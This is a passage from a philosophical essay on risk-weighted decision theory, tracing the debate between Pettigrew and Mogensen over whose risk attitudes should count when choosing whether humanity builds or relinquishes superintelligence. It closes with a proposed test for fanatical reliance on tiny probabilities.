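In his small example, a cautious person with r(p) = p² prefers 2 units for certain to an even chance of 1 or 4, which has a risk-weighted value of 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75. But if the world already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, the same person takes the gamble, because it brings the risk-weighted value of the whole world to 5.57, while the certain 2 units bring it to 5.40. The background is so uncertain that refusing the gamble no longer adds much safety.

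Mogensen adds a crude background to Pettigrew's model. There is a 60% chance of nothing elsewhere, a 20% chance of vast happiness and a 20% chance of vast suffering, each a million times larger than the model's extremes. Survival is then better than extinction for whole-number values of k up to 21. The same background weakens the effect of caution in the superintelligence case. If its three levels are much further apart than the outcomes in the running example, w* for r(p) = p² is about 17 instead of 9. With a wide, smooth spread of possible backgrounds, w* would approach 30.

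### Whose attitude to risk should count

When we choose for other people, we might impose our own caution or boldness on them. Buchak says we should instead use their attitude to risk or, if we don't know it, the most cautious attitude within reason. Her *Weighing the risks of climate change* therefore recommends giving more weight to the worse consequences for future people, while still giving some weight to the better ones.

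Pettigrew extends this idea to groups. He imagines eight hikers roped together below a dangerous part of a mountain. The leader can't consult them, but knows that five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because a fall would injure everyone and the cautious members deserve extra weight. He rejects Buchak's stricter rule, since a one-in-a-million chance that somebody would refuse a risk is no reason to refuse it for them. He also thinks governments may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens would not accept the danger. But most people are cautious, so he concludes that even a donor who likes risk may have to choose cautiously on behalf of future generations.

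Future people might be more willing to take risks than we are, especially in a rich and secure world. Pettigrew answers that those would be the lucky ones, and that the people who suffer in the miserable future have the strongest claim to a say. They would presumably have wanted more caution.

Mogensen (2024) argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that respect for people's risk attitudes doesn't support this way of choosing. In a version of one of his cases with simpler numbers, Afryea and Beom-seok both use r(p) = p², and a draw from 100 tickets determines their welfare.

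| Ticket | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | Afryea 2, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 2, Beom-seok 0 |
| 90–99 | Afryea 5, Beom-seok 2 | Afryea 2, Beom-seok 5 |
| 100 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 2 | Afryea 2, Beom-seok 0 |

Option A is worth 1.99 to Afryea and about 0.02 to Beom-seok. Option B is worth 2 to Afryea and 0.05 to Beom-seok, so both prefer B. But the total is the same under A and B whichever ticket comes up, so applying r to the total makes the options equally good. If everyone got a tiny bonus under A, the method would recommend A even though both people would still prefer B.

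Mogensen thinks that anyone moved by respect for individuals should choose B. Respecting individuals here means working out the gamble's value for each person before combining the results, whereas Pettigrew applies a collective attitude to total welfare. Choosing B can't be a way of producing better outcomes, so Mogensen places the reason for it outside consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters to what we should do. This is awkward for Pettigrew's argument, which he addresses to utilitarians.

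The method that respects individuals also fails for people who may never exist. In the running example, almost everyone in either the flourishing future or the bad one would exist only in that future. Someone who doesn't exist in an outcome has no level of welfare there, so building has no risk-weighted value for that person. We could consult only people who are certain to exist, but their welfare is a negligible part of the astronomical stakes. Their attitudes to risk could still matter on the common-sense view. With r(p) = p², a 60% chance of living another 1,400 years and a 40% chance of immediate death is worth 504 years, far more than the 40 they would have without superintelligence.

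In a reply, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew keeps the principle that the attitudes of the people affected should determine the attitude to risk we use. As Mogensen reports his position, we must justify our choice of r to them, but needn't justify the final decision to each of them. Utilitarianism specifies our aim but leaves r open, so the attitudes of those affected can determine it. Mogensen answers that a requirement to consult those attitudes still has to come from outside utilitarianism. He also doubts that Afryea and Beom-seok would feel respected by someone who used their attitude to risk and then chose the option they both disliked.

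Mogensen's objection seems right about the appeal to respect, but it doesn't show that caution is irrational. Mogensen notes that someone unsure about ordinary averaging might give some credence to the view that we should be especially cautious with the future, while hardly anybody thinks we should be especially reckless with it. Averaging over these theories would make the person slightly cautious. In the example, 20% credence in r(p) = p² and 80% in neutrality gives a w* of about 23. But a theory that permits any attitude to risk wouldn't add to this caution. Neutrality is acceptable on both that theory and the orthodox one, so it is the safer choice for someone torn between them.

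### Removing the smallest number

A person can check whether their recommendation is fanatical without first settling these disputes. They remove the smallest credence or probability, redistribute it proportionally among the remaining views or outcomes, and repeat the calculation. If the recommendation stays the same, they remove the next smallest, and continue until it changes. The last number removed shows how remote a possibility the recommendation depends on.

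| What the person believes | Recommendation | The number it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism, with the one-in-a-million chance of vast suffering | Relinquish | 0.0001% |
| 99.5% classical utilitarianism, 0.5% w = 10,000, same value of happiness | Relinquish | 0.5% |
| 65% classical utilitarianism, 35% w = 100, same value of happiness | Relinquish | 2% |
| Common-sense view with relinquishment worth 0.80 | Relinquish | 38% |

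In the first two rows, the recommendation is fanatical by any ordinary standard. In the third row it depends on the risk of astronomical suffering itself, and in the last row on the risk of extinction. Pettigrew's model also fails the test, because without the two extreme futures, which have probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, even a very cautious donor prefers survival to extinction.

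The check needs to remove opposite extremes together. With a one-in-a-million chance of vast happiness and an equal chance of vast suffering, a person who gives suffering a weight of 10 values building at −899.6. Removing only the chance of vast suffering raises the value to about +100, which is just as fanatical, while removing both chances returns it to +0.40. The check should also remove small credences or probabilities as a group when they push the result in the same direction. Otherwise, a person could hide a fanatical result by dividing one remote scenario into many.

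Failing the test doesn't prove a recommendation wrong, and someone persuaded by Wilkinson may follow it anyway. But they should then put most of their effort into estimating the tiny number, since everything else in the calculation hardly matters. A 2% risk is different because people routinely insure against smaller ones. If better evidence reduced the 2% in the example to one in a million, w* would rise to about 600,000. Among people who judge the choice by a single suffering weight, only those with a higher weight or a lexical view would still relinquish.
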